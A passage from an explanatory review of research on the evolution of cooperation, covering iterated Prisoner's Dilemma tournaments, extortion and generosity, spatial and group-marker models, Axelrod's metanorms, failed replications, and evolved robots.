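Glynatsi and colleagues agreed with Axelrod that a strategy should reciprocate and, at least in long matches or without noise, should not defect first. They added that it should be more generous when moves can go wrong and quicker to retaliate when matches are short. Unlike Axelrod, they concluded that it is fine for a strategy to be clever and "a little envious". Winners usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

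An algorithm had trained many of the best strategies in this study by adjusting lookup tables or small neural networks to score well against a large collection of opponents. Strategies trained with noise coped better with other conditions than those trained without it. Trained strategies also dominated when Knight and colleagues combined the 63 original programs with 209 later ones. They cooperated with other strong strategies and appeared to exploit weak ones. Training for a high score had produced agents that cooperate with partners who can retaliate. This cooperation falls short of altruism and does not protect partners who cannot retaliate.

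A tournament shows which strategies score well against which others under stated rules. Once the scores of every pair are known, anyone can work out which strategy would win in a different mix of the same strategies, as Rapoport and colleagues did. But a designer cannot learn from the scores which mix an agent will meet after release, or how it will do against a partner that was not in the tournament, so adding new kinds of player is informative. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments that included language models alongside the classic strategies and varied the chance that a match would end after each round from 10% to 75%.

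### Teams that sacrifice their members

In 2004 the organisers of an anniversary tournament let people submit more than one program, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that these programs could recognise one another and colluded to raise one member's score. Southampton took the top three places.

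Programs in such a game can communicate only through their moves, so they need something like an agreed opening sequence to recognise each other. After that, one program can cooperate in every round while its teammate defects. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a 200-round match then gives the teammate almost 1,000 points and the helper almost nothing. If a favoured program met 59 such helpers and 173 outsiders, and averaged 500 points against the outsiders (about tit-for-tat's average in the first tournament), its overall average would be about 627. Perfect mutual cooperation with every opponent would give an average of only 600.

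The helpers are extreme altruists in the behavioural sense. Their sacrifice lets a teammate that exploits them beat programs that had cooperated fairly. A researcher who watched only matches within the team would see a lot of giving, and would need to test the helpers with partners from outside the team to discover that it was limited to teammates.

This sacrifice helped the team because the organisers counted only the best individual scores and kept programs with terrible scores in the tournament to the end. Two teammates who simply cooperate earn 6 points a round between them, while a helper and its beneficiary earn 5. Selection on average payoff would therefore favour ordinary cooperation, even among identical copies with a relatedness of 1. In an evolving population, the helpers would soon die out, and the favoured program would then lose its advantage.

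### Evolving populations and the length of the run

Even without mutation, reproduction can overturn the result of a tournament. *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) describes a tournament among all 32 deterministic strategies that use only the previous round. Constant defection won by exploiting strategies that do not respond to defection. When the strategies reproduced according to their scores, the exploited strategies died out, and the defectors could no longer score enough to survive.

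Axelrod added mutation in a 1987 simulation. Each strategy was a string of 70 choices, one for each of the 64 possible histories of the last three rounds and six for the opening of the game. That allows 2<sup>70</sup> strategies, and each population contained 20. The runs lasted 50 to 150 generations. Most of the successful strategies resembled tit-for-tat, but *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that even these short runs contained collapses into defection followed by recoveries.

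Binmore points out that strategies that defect first were thriving after 50 generations in 11 of 40 runs. Axelrod expected them to disappear once they had driven out the strategies they exploited, as constant defectors do. But in the 1990s Probst ran many much longer simulations and found that tit-for-tat and its relatives did well early on, while strategies that defect first took over later.

A simple example of such a strategy is tat-for-tit, which follows the win-stay, lose-shift rule but starts by defecting. Two tat-for-tit players defect once and then cooperate with each other, but against a partner that never retaliates, a tat-for-tit player defects forever. A population of them would cooperate close to 100% of the time and would still exploit any unconditional helper who arrived. The rate of helping within a population is therefore a poor guide to how its members would treat a stranger.

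In 1991 Kristian Lindgren let strategies evolve memories of up to five moves, included occasional errors, and ran the simulation for as many as 90,000 generations. Cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. A 1993 study by David Fogel fell between Axelrod's work and Lindgren's in scale, with 100 individuals and usually 200 generations. Cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but García and van Veelen point out that the runs were too short to check whether it would also collapse.

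The difference arises because the two-step invasions described earlier depend on chance and may take a long time to happen. Suppose an invasion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in each generation. Cooperation would then survive a run of 50 generations 95% of the time and a run of 150 generations 86% of the time. A run of 90,000 generations would probably contain dozens of collapses, provided cooperation recovered reasonably quickly after each one. Whether a population looks stable could therefore depend on the length of the run. Long runs also let researchers measure the share of time the population spends cooperating, which researchers cannot determine from the last generation alone.

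### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the last round can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. A player with an extortion strategy uses this to guarantee a larger gain than the partner's, measured from the payoff each would get if both defected.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, one extortioner helps with probability 0.6 after its partner has helped and never after a refusal. If the partner helps in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner helps in 0.6y of them. Their average payoffs over a long game are:

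- for the partner, 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y
- for the extortioner, 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y

The extortioner's gain is always three times the partner's. A partner that adapts to increase its own payoff will still help more, since each act of help lowers its payoff by 1 and brings back 1.8. It ends up helping in every round and gains 0.8 a round, while the extortioner gains 2.4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning: an opponent that maximises its own return ends up behaving as the extortioner wants. The learner looks generous because it helps in every round while the extortioner helps in only 60% of them, but a selfish agent would do the same.

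Extortion can work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which human subjects played against programs. When games were long and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

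A generous strategy can offer a learner the same incentive without taking the larger share. Suppose it always helps after the partner has helped, and helps with probability 0.4 after a refusal. Each further act of help still improves the partner's payoff by 0.8, but now both players get 2 a round once the partner always helps. If the partner helps less, the generous player bears three times as much of the loss. The long-run averages for these two strategies and constant defection are as follows:

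| Payoff per round to | Against the generous player | Against the extortioner | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Extortioner | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant defector | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 1.5 to 0.5 when they meet. But generous players get 2 from one another, while two extortioners each wait for the other to help and get nothing. In a large population of generous players, a rare extortioner earns 1.5 while the others earn almost 2, so selection removes it. Population size matters because generous players need enough generous partners to offset their low score against the extortioner. With these payoffs, a lone extortioner does better than the rest in a population of three, equally well in one of four, and worse in any larger one.

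Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found the same pattern when they simulated evolution among all strategies that depend only on the previous round. Extortion flourished only in very small populations. In larger ones it sometimes helped cooperation get started, and the payoffs in the table show why. A generous player among constant defectors loses 0.4 a round and cannot spread. An extortioner earns the same as the defectors, so extortioners can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than about 44% of the population, the generous player gains more from them than it loses to the defectors.

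Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies resist invasion and dominate evolving populations, and in some conditions do better than win-stay, lose-shift. These results concern resistance to selection, so neutral drift can still erode generosity in such populations. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* presents a strategy with a three-round memory against which no mutant has a selective advantage, for any population size and any benefit-to-cost ratio, but neutral drift can still displace this strategy too.

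Extortioners can persist in a large population if their victims belong to a different one. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them, which evolve separately. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to the hosts' behavior, and the slower hosts gained the advantage by evolving to extort them. Because hosts played only against microbes, they avoided the losses that extortioners inflict on one another. A population that resists exploiters among its own members may therefore still be exploited by another population that evolves more slowly.

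### When the payoffs evolve too

All the simulations described so far kept the payoffs fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let mutations change both the payoffs and the strategies. In their model, help that is worth more to the recipient also costs the helper more. The populations have 100 members, and the benefit B and the cost C start at 3 and 1 and change along the line B = 1.25C + 1.75.

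| Cost C | Benefit B | Gain from mutual cooperation, B − C | Ratio B/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 4.2 | 7 | 2.8 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

At first nearly everyone cooperates, so a player's success depends on the gain from mutual cooperation. Selection favours a mutation that raises both B and C because it increases that gain. As more such mutations spread, the population moves down the table.

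The ratio of benefit to cost falls at the same time, and resistance to defectors depends on this ratio. Stewart and Plotkin derived exact conditions for a strategy to be robust, meaning that selection favours no mutant against it. By their formulas, win-stay, lose-shift stops being robust when the ratio falls to 2, and the generous strategy from the previous example, which forgives 40% of refusals, stops being robust at 1.67. Stricter strategies such as tit-for-tat remain robust, but the range of robust cooperative strategies shrinks while the range of robust defecting strategies grows. Random mutation then produces successful defectors more and more often, and cooperators that could displace them less and less often.

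Eventually defection takes over, and average payoffs often fall even though mutual cooperation would now yield higher payoffs than ever. Each change in the payoffs benefited a population of cooperators when it spread, so a researcher who checked only whether the agents were cooperating and getting richer would have missed the warning visible in the ratio B/C.

Whether cooperation collapses depends on how its cost changes with its benefit. Cooperation stays stable if mutations raise the benefit and leave the cost unchanged. It becomes more common if the cost rises faster than the benefit, because cooperators then gain by lowering the stakes, which raises the ratio of benefit to cost. When Stewart and Plotkin let a lone helper recover part of the benefit it provides, cooperation still collapsed, but the game then changed into one where helping is worthwhile if the other player refuses, and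 the players settled into taking turns. A test of whether helping persists should therefore let the stakes change if they could change in the world the agents are meant for.

### Strategies that agents learn

Recent work has replaced selection with learning and found that apparently minor settings can decide the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played one another. Each learner had two adjustable probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player cooperated and one for cooperating after the other player defected. The second probability measures forgiveness. At every step, each learner moved both probabilities in the direction that would most improve its own average payoff.

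When all agents learned at the same speed, the population ended in constant defection. When some learned faster than others, with the same average speed, it ended in generous tit-for-tat and nearly the best possible payoffs. In both populations, agents first became almost completely unforgiving. But in the mixed population, slow learners were still likely to return cooperation by then. Cooperating with them earned higher payoffs than defecting, so the others learned to cooperate too. In the uniform population, too few such partners remained for cooperation to recover.

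The learners then became more forgiving until the difference between their two probabilities had fallen to c/b, where an agent gains exactly as much as it loses by helping once more. A constant defector in such a population would earn as much as everyone else. The learners would respond to defectors by forgiving less, however, and Wolfe and Plotkin found that cooperation in mixed populations could recover from disturbances. They proved that recovery is impossible when all the learning speeds are equal. A programmer who gave every agent the same speed for convenience could wrongly conclude that selfish learners never cooperate.

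Learning can also find strategies that people had missed. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes one called memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which beats most known strategies one-on-one and dominates evolving populations.

Whether learned cooperation lasts depends partly on whether the agents keep exploring by trying random actions. Many simulations reduce the rate of exploration to zero, so the agents eventually settle. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept the rate constant in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. Q-learners estimate the long-term value of each action in each situation and usually choose the action with the higher estimate. Two Q-learners with a memory of one round have 256 possible pairs of strategies, and they kept moving between cooperative and uncooperative pairs.

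Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time spent in each. Under some settings, the agents cooperated most of the time, usually through win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer could predict these settings fairly well by comparing the gap between an agent's estimates for its two actions under cooperation with the same gap under defection. A wide gap makes a run of bad luck less likely to reverse the agent's choice.

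Their interest in the subject came from pricing software. Two sellers whose programs learn to keep prices high are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma sense, and their customers pay more as a result.

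## Models with neighbourhoods, group markers and punishment, and what replication found

In most of the simulations described so far, any agent could meet any other, and an agent could respond to a defector only by refusing to help it. People and animals meet their neighbours more often than strangers, many favour their own group, and some punish cheats. In a well-known model of each of these behaviours, cooperation survived among agents with no memory of past meetings. Other researchers later rebuilt the programs, changed details that had seemed unimportant, and in several cases got the opposite result.

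### Cooperators on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May put players on a square grid. Each player either always cooperates or always defects. In every round it plays its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it plays, a defector earns T from each cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, with all players updating at the same time.

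T is the temptation to defect, and the most striking patterns appeared when it was between 1.8 and 2. Suppose T is 1.85 and a single defector appears in a world of cooperators. It earns 8 × 1.85 = 14.8. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so all eight neighbours defect in the next round. A defector at a corner of the resulting three-by-three block still touches five cooperators and earns 9.25, which is also more than 9, so the block grows to five by five. Now a defector in the middle of a side touches only three cooperators and earns 5.55, while the cooperators facing it earn 6, so it switches to cooperation.

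The corners of the defectors' territory keep advancing while its straight sides retreat, and the grid fills with shifting patterns in which both types survive. From most random starts, cooperators settle at about 32% of the population. They survive because those inside a cluster meet mostly other cooperators. The grid creates this assortment without agents having to recognise each other.

Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected to updating every player at once, arguing that individuals in most societies act at different times. They kept the same rules, 99 by 99 grid and single defector in the middle, but updated one randomly chosen player at a time. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting. The same happened from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

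The difference comes from the scores. On a straight front, a defector earning 5.55 sees cooperators earning 6 and switches to cooperation. When everyone updates together, the defectors beside it switch too, and the whole front moves forward. When it switches alone, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and earn 7.4, while the highest-scoring cooperator it can see earns 7, so it goes back to defecting. Cooperators can no longer advance, but defectors at corners still can, because they earn 9.25, more than any cooperator, whatever the order of updating.

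Huberman and Glance also tried letting players act on out-of-date scores. Cooperation then came back, and longer delays produced more of it.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators can survive one-at-a-time updating, and some randomness as well, when the temptation is lower. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, make it possible to see for which payoffs each side is right. They rebuilt the model on an 81 by 81 grid and made four small changes to it, one at a time, with T at 1.85:

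| Change to the program | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | about 32% |
| Players choose at random in 4% of updates | about 15% |
| Players choose at random in 5% of updates | about 3%, nearly all from the random choices |
| Players do not play themselves | none, apart from small clusters that a little randomness destroys |
| Players update one at a time | none |
| Two defectors earn 0.1 from each other instead of 0 | none, apart from small clusters that some randomness destroys |

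They then set T to 1.3 and made all four changes together, with 5% of choices made at random. The share of cooperators rose from 25% at the start to more than half by the end.

Without self-play, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns 8. At T = 1.3, a defector at the corner of a block of defectors earns only 6.8 (5 × 1.3 from cooperators and 3 × 0.1 from other defectors), so the block stops growing while it is still small. At T = 1.85, a corner defector earns 9.55, more than the cooperator, so the block keeps growing.

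Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the payoffs that they and the 1992 paper had used for the famous pictures, but clusters can protect cooperation when defecting is less tempting, as Nowak and colleagues said. The 1992 result at T = 1.85 was very fragile. *Robustness and fragility* cites work by Mukherji and colleagues in which cooperation vanished once about 15% of the players were not synchronised with the rest.

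Two of the four changes also affect what the game represents. With the original payoffs, a player facing a defector gets zero whether it cooperates or defects, so the game is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma. Self-play makes sense if each cell stands for a family whose members deal with one another. But it gives every cooperator a guaranteed payoff that a defector lacks, and at T = 1.85 cooperation could not survive without it.

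Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, tested a much wider range of conditions, with four or eight neighbours, both orders of updating and three rules for copying neighbours. The order of updating made little difference overall. Space helped cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only over a small range of payoffs.

Part of that range follows from a simple condition. Suppose players have four neighbours and play the donation game with benefit b and cost c. In a two-by-two cluster of cooperators surrounded by defectors, each cooperator helps four neighbours and receives help from two, which leaves it with 2b − 4c. A defector next to the cluster receives help from one cooperator and earns b. If players copy their most successful neighbour, the cluster can grow only when

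2b − 4c > b, or b > 4c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the values used in earlier sections, the cooperators earn 2 and the defectors beside them earn 3, so the cluster cannot grow. With b = 5, the cooperators earn 6 and the defectors 5.

Randomness in copying narrows the range further. Hauert found that cooperators could hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players copied neighbours with a probability proportional to their scores. These runs were short, with 24 generations for the population to settle and 24 more for measurement. Hauert notes that short runs tend to overstate the share of the rarer strategy, so the helpful range may be even smaller over long runs.

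Other kinds of structure can add to the effect of space. In Johnson and Smirnov (2021), *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, agents inherit both a strategy and a time slot in which to act. Under several update rules, cooperators spread even with some payoffs for which they would have died out with spatial structure alone. Researchers now routinely vary the update rules in such studies, largely because of the dispute over the 1992 model.

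### When space reduces cooperation

The grid helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they do best beside one another. In the snowdrift game, they do not need each other's company so much. Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, describes two drivers stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the warm car. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the road takes work worth c, which they share if both shovel. With b = 3 and c = 2, a driver's payoffs are:

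| | Other driver shovels | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver shovels | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Driver waits | 3 | 0 |

A driver does better by waiting if the other shovels, but by shovelling if the other waits. The game is therefore not a social dilemma in the strict sense used here. A driver who shovels alone also gains by it, so doing so is not altruistic.

In a large population with random partners, both types persist. If a share x of drivers shovel, a shoveller's average payoff is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x and a waiter's is 3x. These are equal when x is one half, and whichever type makes up less than half the population does better.

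Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli put the snowdrift game on a grid in 2004 and found that the grid usually reduced cooperation compared with random mixing. A player in this game does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so compact clusters of shovellers do not last. Waiters replace shovellers in the clusters, and when shovelling takes a lot of effort, only thin branching lines of shovellers remain. Cooperators in the snowdrift game can survive among defectors, so they do not need the clusters that protect cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

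EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, describes this result as very robust. It holds on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and with simultaneous or one-at-a-time updating. It holds less well when each agent inherits a probability of shovelling instead of always or never shovelling. With simultaneous updating, EvoLudo then shows about 10% cooperation on a grid, compared with 30% under random mixing. When agents update one at a time, the grid increases cooperation instead.

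The effect of neighbourhoods on cooperation also depends on how agents die and reproduce. Under death-birth updating, an agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. EvoLudo's *Social Dilemmas* finds no trace of the harmful effect of space under that rule, though it remains under other rules. We therefore can't safely claim that neighbourhoods generally favour or hinder cooperation. Whether agents cooperate more with neighbours than in a freely mixing population depends on which game they play and how successful behaviour spreads among them.

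### Helping one's own group

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's 2006 model places agents on a 50 by 50 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent carries one of four visible markers, which might stand for a colour or an accent, and inherits two rules. One determines whether it helps neighbours with the same marker, and the other whether it helps neighbours with a different one. An agent can therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own group or only other groups.

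In each cycle, a newcomer with random traits arrives in an empty cell. Every agent begins the cycle with a 12% chance of reproducing and meets up to four neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers the agent's chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. If an agent reproduces, its child inherits its marker and rules, with a 0.5% chance of mutation in each trait, and goes into an empty adjacent cell. Each agent then has a 10% chance of dying.

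After 2,000 cycles, agents that helped only their own group made up about 75% of the population. Those that helped everyone made up 15%, those that helped nobody 8%, and those that helped only other groups 2%. Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the size of the grid, the length of the run, the number of markers and the amount a helper gives up, and the ranking barely changed. Agents remember nothing, so they cannot be helping in order to get a favour back later. The help is altruistic in the behavioural sense, though limited to part of the population.

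The model seemed to show that favouring one's own group can make cooperation possible. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) tested this in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It* by removing the group markers, the placement of children next to their parents, or both. They ran each version 30 times at each of six benefit-to-cost ratios from 1.5 to 4.

Cooperation never took hold when children went to random cells, with or without markers. When children stayed close, cooperation rose to about the same peak in both versions. The versions diverged only after about 300 cycles, when the grid filled up, clusters of helpers met clusters of defectors, and cooperation without markers began to decline. The version with markers ended with over 40 percentage points more cooperation at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, but under 10 points more at a ratio of 4.

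The reason is that neighbours in this model are mostly close kin. About three quarters of all meetings are between agents descended from the same newcomer. A neighbour with the same marker is a relative 89% of the time, and a relative has the same marker 95% of the time. Helping one's own group is therefore an accurate way of helping one's own family, and Hamilton's rule explains why it spreads. If mutation can produce agents that recognise relatives directly, these come to make up about 76% of the population, and agents that follow the markers fall to about 16%.

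Kinship also limits how many neighbours agents can have before helping declines, because the more neighbours an agent has, the smaller the share that are family. Own-group helpers do best with about six neighbours, and with sixteen they are no more common than agents that help nobody. Doubling the grid still leaves each agent with four neighbours, so it is a weak test of whether helping survives as numbers grow.

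Agents that help everyone make up only 15% of the population, but their share rises to more than 80% if the program excludes own-group helpers, and they then easily hold off defectors. They lose ground to own-group helpers, who accept their help across the border between two groups and give none back. Before the grid fills, the two types are about evenly matched, and universal helpers led for a while in 16 of 50 runs. A researcher who stopped at cycle 200 could therefore have reported that universal altruism was rising.

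Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, reports that removing groups from the model led to more cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that Kaznatcheev and Shultz saw when agents gave up a lot to help. But like them, Bausch found that the outcome depended on the model's geography. The two papers differ on what markers add, but in both, favouring one's group is not what gets cooperation started.

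Other researchers reproduced Hammond and Axelrod's figures with new code, but the interpretation held up less well. Favouritism towards strangers who share an accent or a flag is puzzling because those strangers are not family, whereas in the model most agents that share a marker are related. The result also bears on transfer to new partners, because an agent that evolved to help only agents with its own marker would refuse any newcomer with an unfamiliar one, however cooperative the agent's home population had looked.

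### Punishing those who fail to punish

Punishment can single out the free rider, unlike withholding contributions from a common pot. But punishing leaves the punisher worse off while the whole group benefits from the deterrent, so each member would do better to leave it to others. In 1986, Axelrod modelled a possible solution, a rule that those who fail to punish are themselves punished. He called this rule a metanorm.

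The model has 20 agents. Each inherits a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, both in steps of one seventh from 0 to 1. In each generation every agent gets four opportunities to defect. Each opportunity comes with a known chance S that any given agent will see it, drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent defects if its boldness exceeds S. Those who see the defection punish it with a probability equal to their vengefulness. Under the metanorm, anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass may in turn be noticed, again with chance S, and punished by the others. The payoffs are as follows:

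| Action | Payoff to the agent who acts | Payoff to others |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 | −1 to each of the other 19 |
| Punishing a defector | −2 | −9 to the defector |
| Punishing someone who let a defection pass | −2 | −9 to that agent |

After each generation, agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Each of the six binary digits that encode an agent's two traits then has a 1% chance of flipping.

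Axelrod ran the version without the metanorm five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with widespread defection and almost no punishment, two with little of either, and one with strong punishment and hardly any defection. Axelrod correctly judged that the norm would usually collapse eventually. With the metanorm, all five runs ended with high vengefulness and very little defection. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

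Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 program and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations. At generation 100 the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but in most runs it collapsed over the following hundreds of thousands of generations. They also proved that the starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can carry the population from any state to any other. They stress that nobody had the computing power for such runs in 1986.

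The collapse begins with the norm's own success. Suppose all agents are fully vengeful. A defection gives the defector 3 and takes 1 from everyone else, which puts it 4 ahead. On average, 19S agents see it and punish, so the defector loses 171S, while the other agents lose 2S each by punishing. The defector comes out ahead only if

4 > 169S, or S < 4/169,

which is about 2.4%. Selection therefore favours agents that defect only when they are almost certain not to be seen.

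The metanorm gives agents little reason to punish such defections. An agent that sees one loses 2 points if it punishes. If it doesn't, each of the other 18 agents notices with probability S and takes 9 points from it, an expected loss of 162S. That loss is 3.24 points at S = 2%, which makes punishing the better choice, but only 1.62 at S = 1%, which does not. When boldness falls a little below its best level, selection therefore starts to favour agents that punish less.

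Often no agent defects. The program only allows boldness in steps of about 14%, so most agents in a population where defection is rare have a boldness of zero. When no one defects, all agents get the same score, so vengefulness changes by neutral drift. If it has drifted low enough by the time a bold mutant appears, the mutant defects unpunished and its descendants take over.

Getting back to cooperation is much harder. Among 19 agents that always defect, a lone punisher sees about half the defections and loses 19 a round by punishing them, while each defector loses about 4.5. Punishing the bystanders as well widens this gap.

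Galan and Izquierdo then changed Axelrod's penalties, which were extreme. An agent could gain 3 from defecting in a round and lose up to 171 for it, but it could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may complain to a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they rarely complain as loudly to those who said nothing about it. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. An agent that failed to punish a defection could now expect to lose only 16.2S, where S is the chance of being seen. This was less than the 2 it would lose by punishing, unless S was above about 12%. In a vengeful population, defecting would not have been worthwhile when the chance of being seen was that high.

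Increasing the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 strengthened the norm, which held in almost all of 1,000 runs of 200,000 generations each. The larger gain raises the threshold for worthwhile defection to 11/169, or 6.5%, so defections remain common enough for the group to catch and punish those who ignore them.

The steps in boldness probably strengthen this effect. In a fully vengeful population, an agent with a boldness of one seventh scores about 1.15 less than the others per opportunity when the temptation is 3, but only 0.15 less when it is 10. Slightly bold agents are therefore at much less of a disadvantage when the temptation is higher, and their occasional defections lead selection to preserve vengefulness. Galan and Izquierdo found that a lower punishment works in much the same way.

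They add that the result depends on the model using a single trait for punishing defectors and for punishing those who look away. If these could evolve separately, agents could obey the norm and punish defectors without taking the loss that comes with enforcing the metanorm, and they would do better than agents that took it. The norm would then be unlikely to last at any level of temptation to defect.

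The way agents reproduce also mattered. Galan and Izquierdo tried three other selection rules, all of which favour successful agents, as Axelrod's does. In one, the program repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score. All three make reproduction more random than Axelrod's rule does, so vengefulness drifts further between defections. Under the random-pair rule, the norm collapsed quickly, and in the long run the probability of finding it collapsed was close to 100%.

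Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, also found that the norm can collapse, but much less often. They report Galan and Izquierdo's figure as nearly 70% of runs after a million generations. In their own 1,000 runs of the same length, the norm collapsed in 128, or 13%.

They traced the gap to what the program does when everyone has the same score. Every score then equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so every agent qualifies for two copies. Galan and Izquierdo's program made 40 agents and deleted 20 at random. Mahmoud and colleagues copied each agent once. Random deletion speeds up drift, and in one of their examples it lowered average vengefulness from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation without any defection. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a note that the treatment of ties could change the long-term results.

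The two teams also describe the effect of mutation differently. Galan and Izquierdo found that cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% made the collapse happen sooner, because vengefulness had more time to drift between defections. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed that collapse becomes more common below 1%, peaking at 80% of runs when the rate is about 0.5%. But none of their runs collapsed at 0.01%. Collapse requires both a spell of drift and a bold mutant to exploit it, and at very low rates the mutant may not appear in time. They ran the model only ten times for most of these rates, so the relationship between mutation rate and collapse is uncertain.

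### Fragile mechanisms and artefacts

If a result disappears when someone changes the program, the mechanism behind it may work only under limited conditions, or the result may be an artefact. Galan and Izquierdo trace artefacts to arbitrary assumptions that the modeller does not expect to matter, to the translation of an ambiguous description into code, and to the way a computer runs the code, such as how it rounds numbers.

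One way to tell a fragile but real mechanism from an artefact is to ask what the changed setting represents. A cluster of cooperators grows only if b > 4c, a condition that depends on the benefit of help, its cost and the number of neighbours. The mechanism is fragile but real, because these quantities exist outside the program and a biologist could in principle measure them to predict where clusters will hold. The difference between 13% and 70% of runs depends on how a program handles a twenty-way tie, which doesn't obviously correspond to any feature of a society. Either percentage would therefore be an artefact if taken as an estimate of how often real norms fail. The process behind both percentages is not an artefact, because vengefulness drifted away under both treatments of ties and under all the selection rules.

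Simultaneous updating suits insects that all breed in the same season and then die, and Hauert uses it to represent such populations, but it does not suit people in a town. Huberman and Glance's objection therefore counts against using the 1992 patterns at T = 1.85 to explain cooperation among people, but much less against using them for some insects.

Researchers can also vary the unstated choices systematically, as Radax and Rengs (2009) did in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma* with a 1998 model by Joshua Epstein. Agents wander over a 30 by 30 grid, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever is next to them, and die if their wealth falls below zero. Those that become rich enough have children with the same strategy. When two defectors meet, both lose wealth, so defectors cannot survive by playing only each other. Epstein reported that an average of 779 cooperators and 121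 defectors filled the grid.

Radax and Rengs worked only from the published description. Their first version behaved much like the original in all five of Epstein's settings, but its swings were larger and the numbers did not match. They listed seven choices that the description left open or that they thought should not matter, such as whether a dead agent leaves the grid at once or at the end of the round, and whether a child's starting wealth comes out of its parent's. Each choice had two options, which gave 128 versions, and they ran each version 30 times in each of two settings.

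In the setting with no maximum age, 127 of the 128 versions differed from Epstein's results by more than chance would easily explain. The remaining version updated all agents together, which Epstein had explicitly said the original did not do. Chance cannot account for 127 failures, although it could make a single faithful copy fail, because Radax and Rengs compared two numbers for each version and accepted a 5% risk of error each time. They suspect that the original program contained assumptions that the article never mentioned. Their work supports Epstein's claim that cooperators can survive in a world of this kind, but it gives much less reason to trust the figure of 779 out of 900.

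## Digital organisms and evolved robots

In the models described so far, helping is a ready-made move, and a single mutation can turn a defector into a reciprocator. Robots and digital organisms must first evolve the behaviour that helps others. An evolved robot, usually a simulated one, has a neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds, and its genes set the strengths of the network's connections. A digital organism is a short program that copies itself, sometimes with errors, and competes with other programs for space or processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes one such world, Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990. Although Ray wrote no rule for either behaviour, some programs evolved to run parts of their identical neighbours' code, which benefited both, and others evolved to steal processor time from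 these cooperators.

### Why reciprocity is harder with a body

André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of robots collecting food in an arena one metre square. Occasionally a robot got stuck and changed colour. It could eventually free itself, but it came loose five times faster if its partner moved to within a centimetre and stayed there, which left the partner less time to forage. To help, a robot had to detect the colour, steer to its partner, wait, and then go back to foraging.

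Populations of 100 robots evolved for 500 generations, in ten runs with clones as partners and ten with unrelated partners. Clones evolved to help about four times as often as chance contact would produce. Unrelated robots helped at about 15% of that chance rate, because they kept away from stuck partners to avoid collisions.

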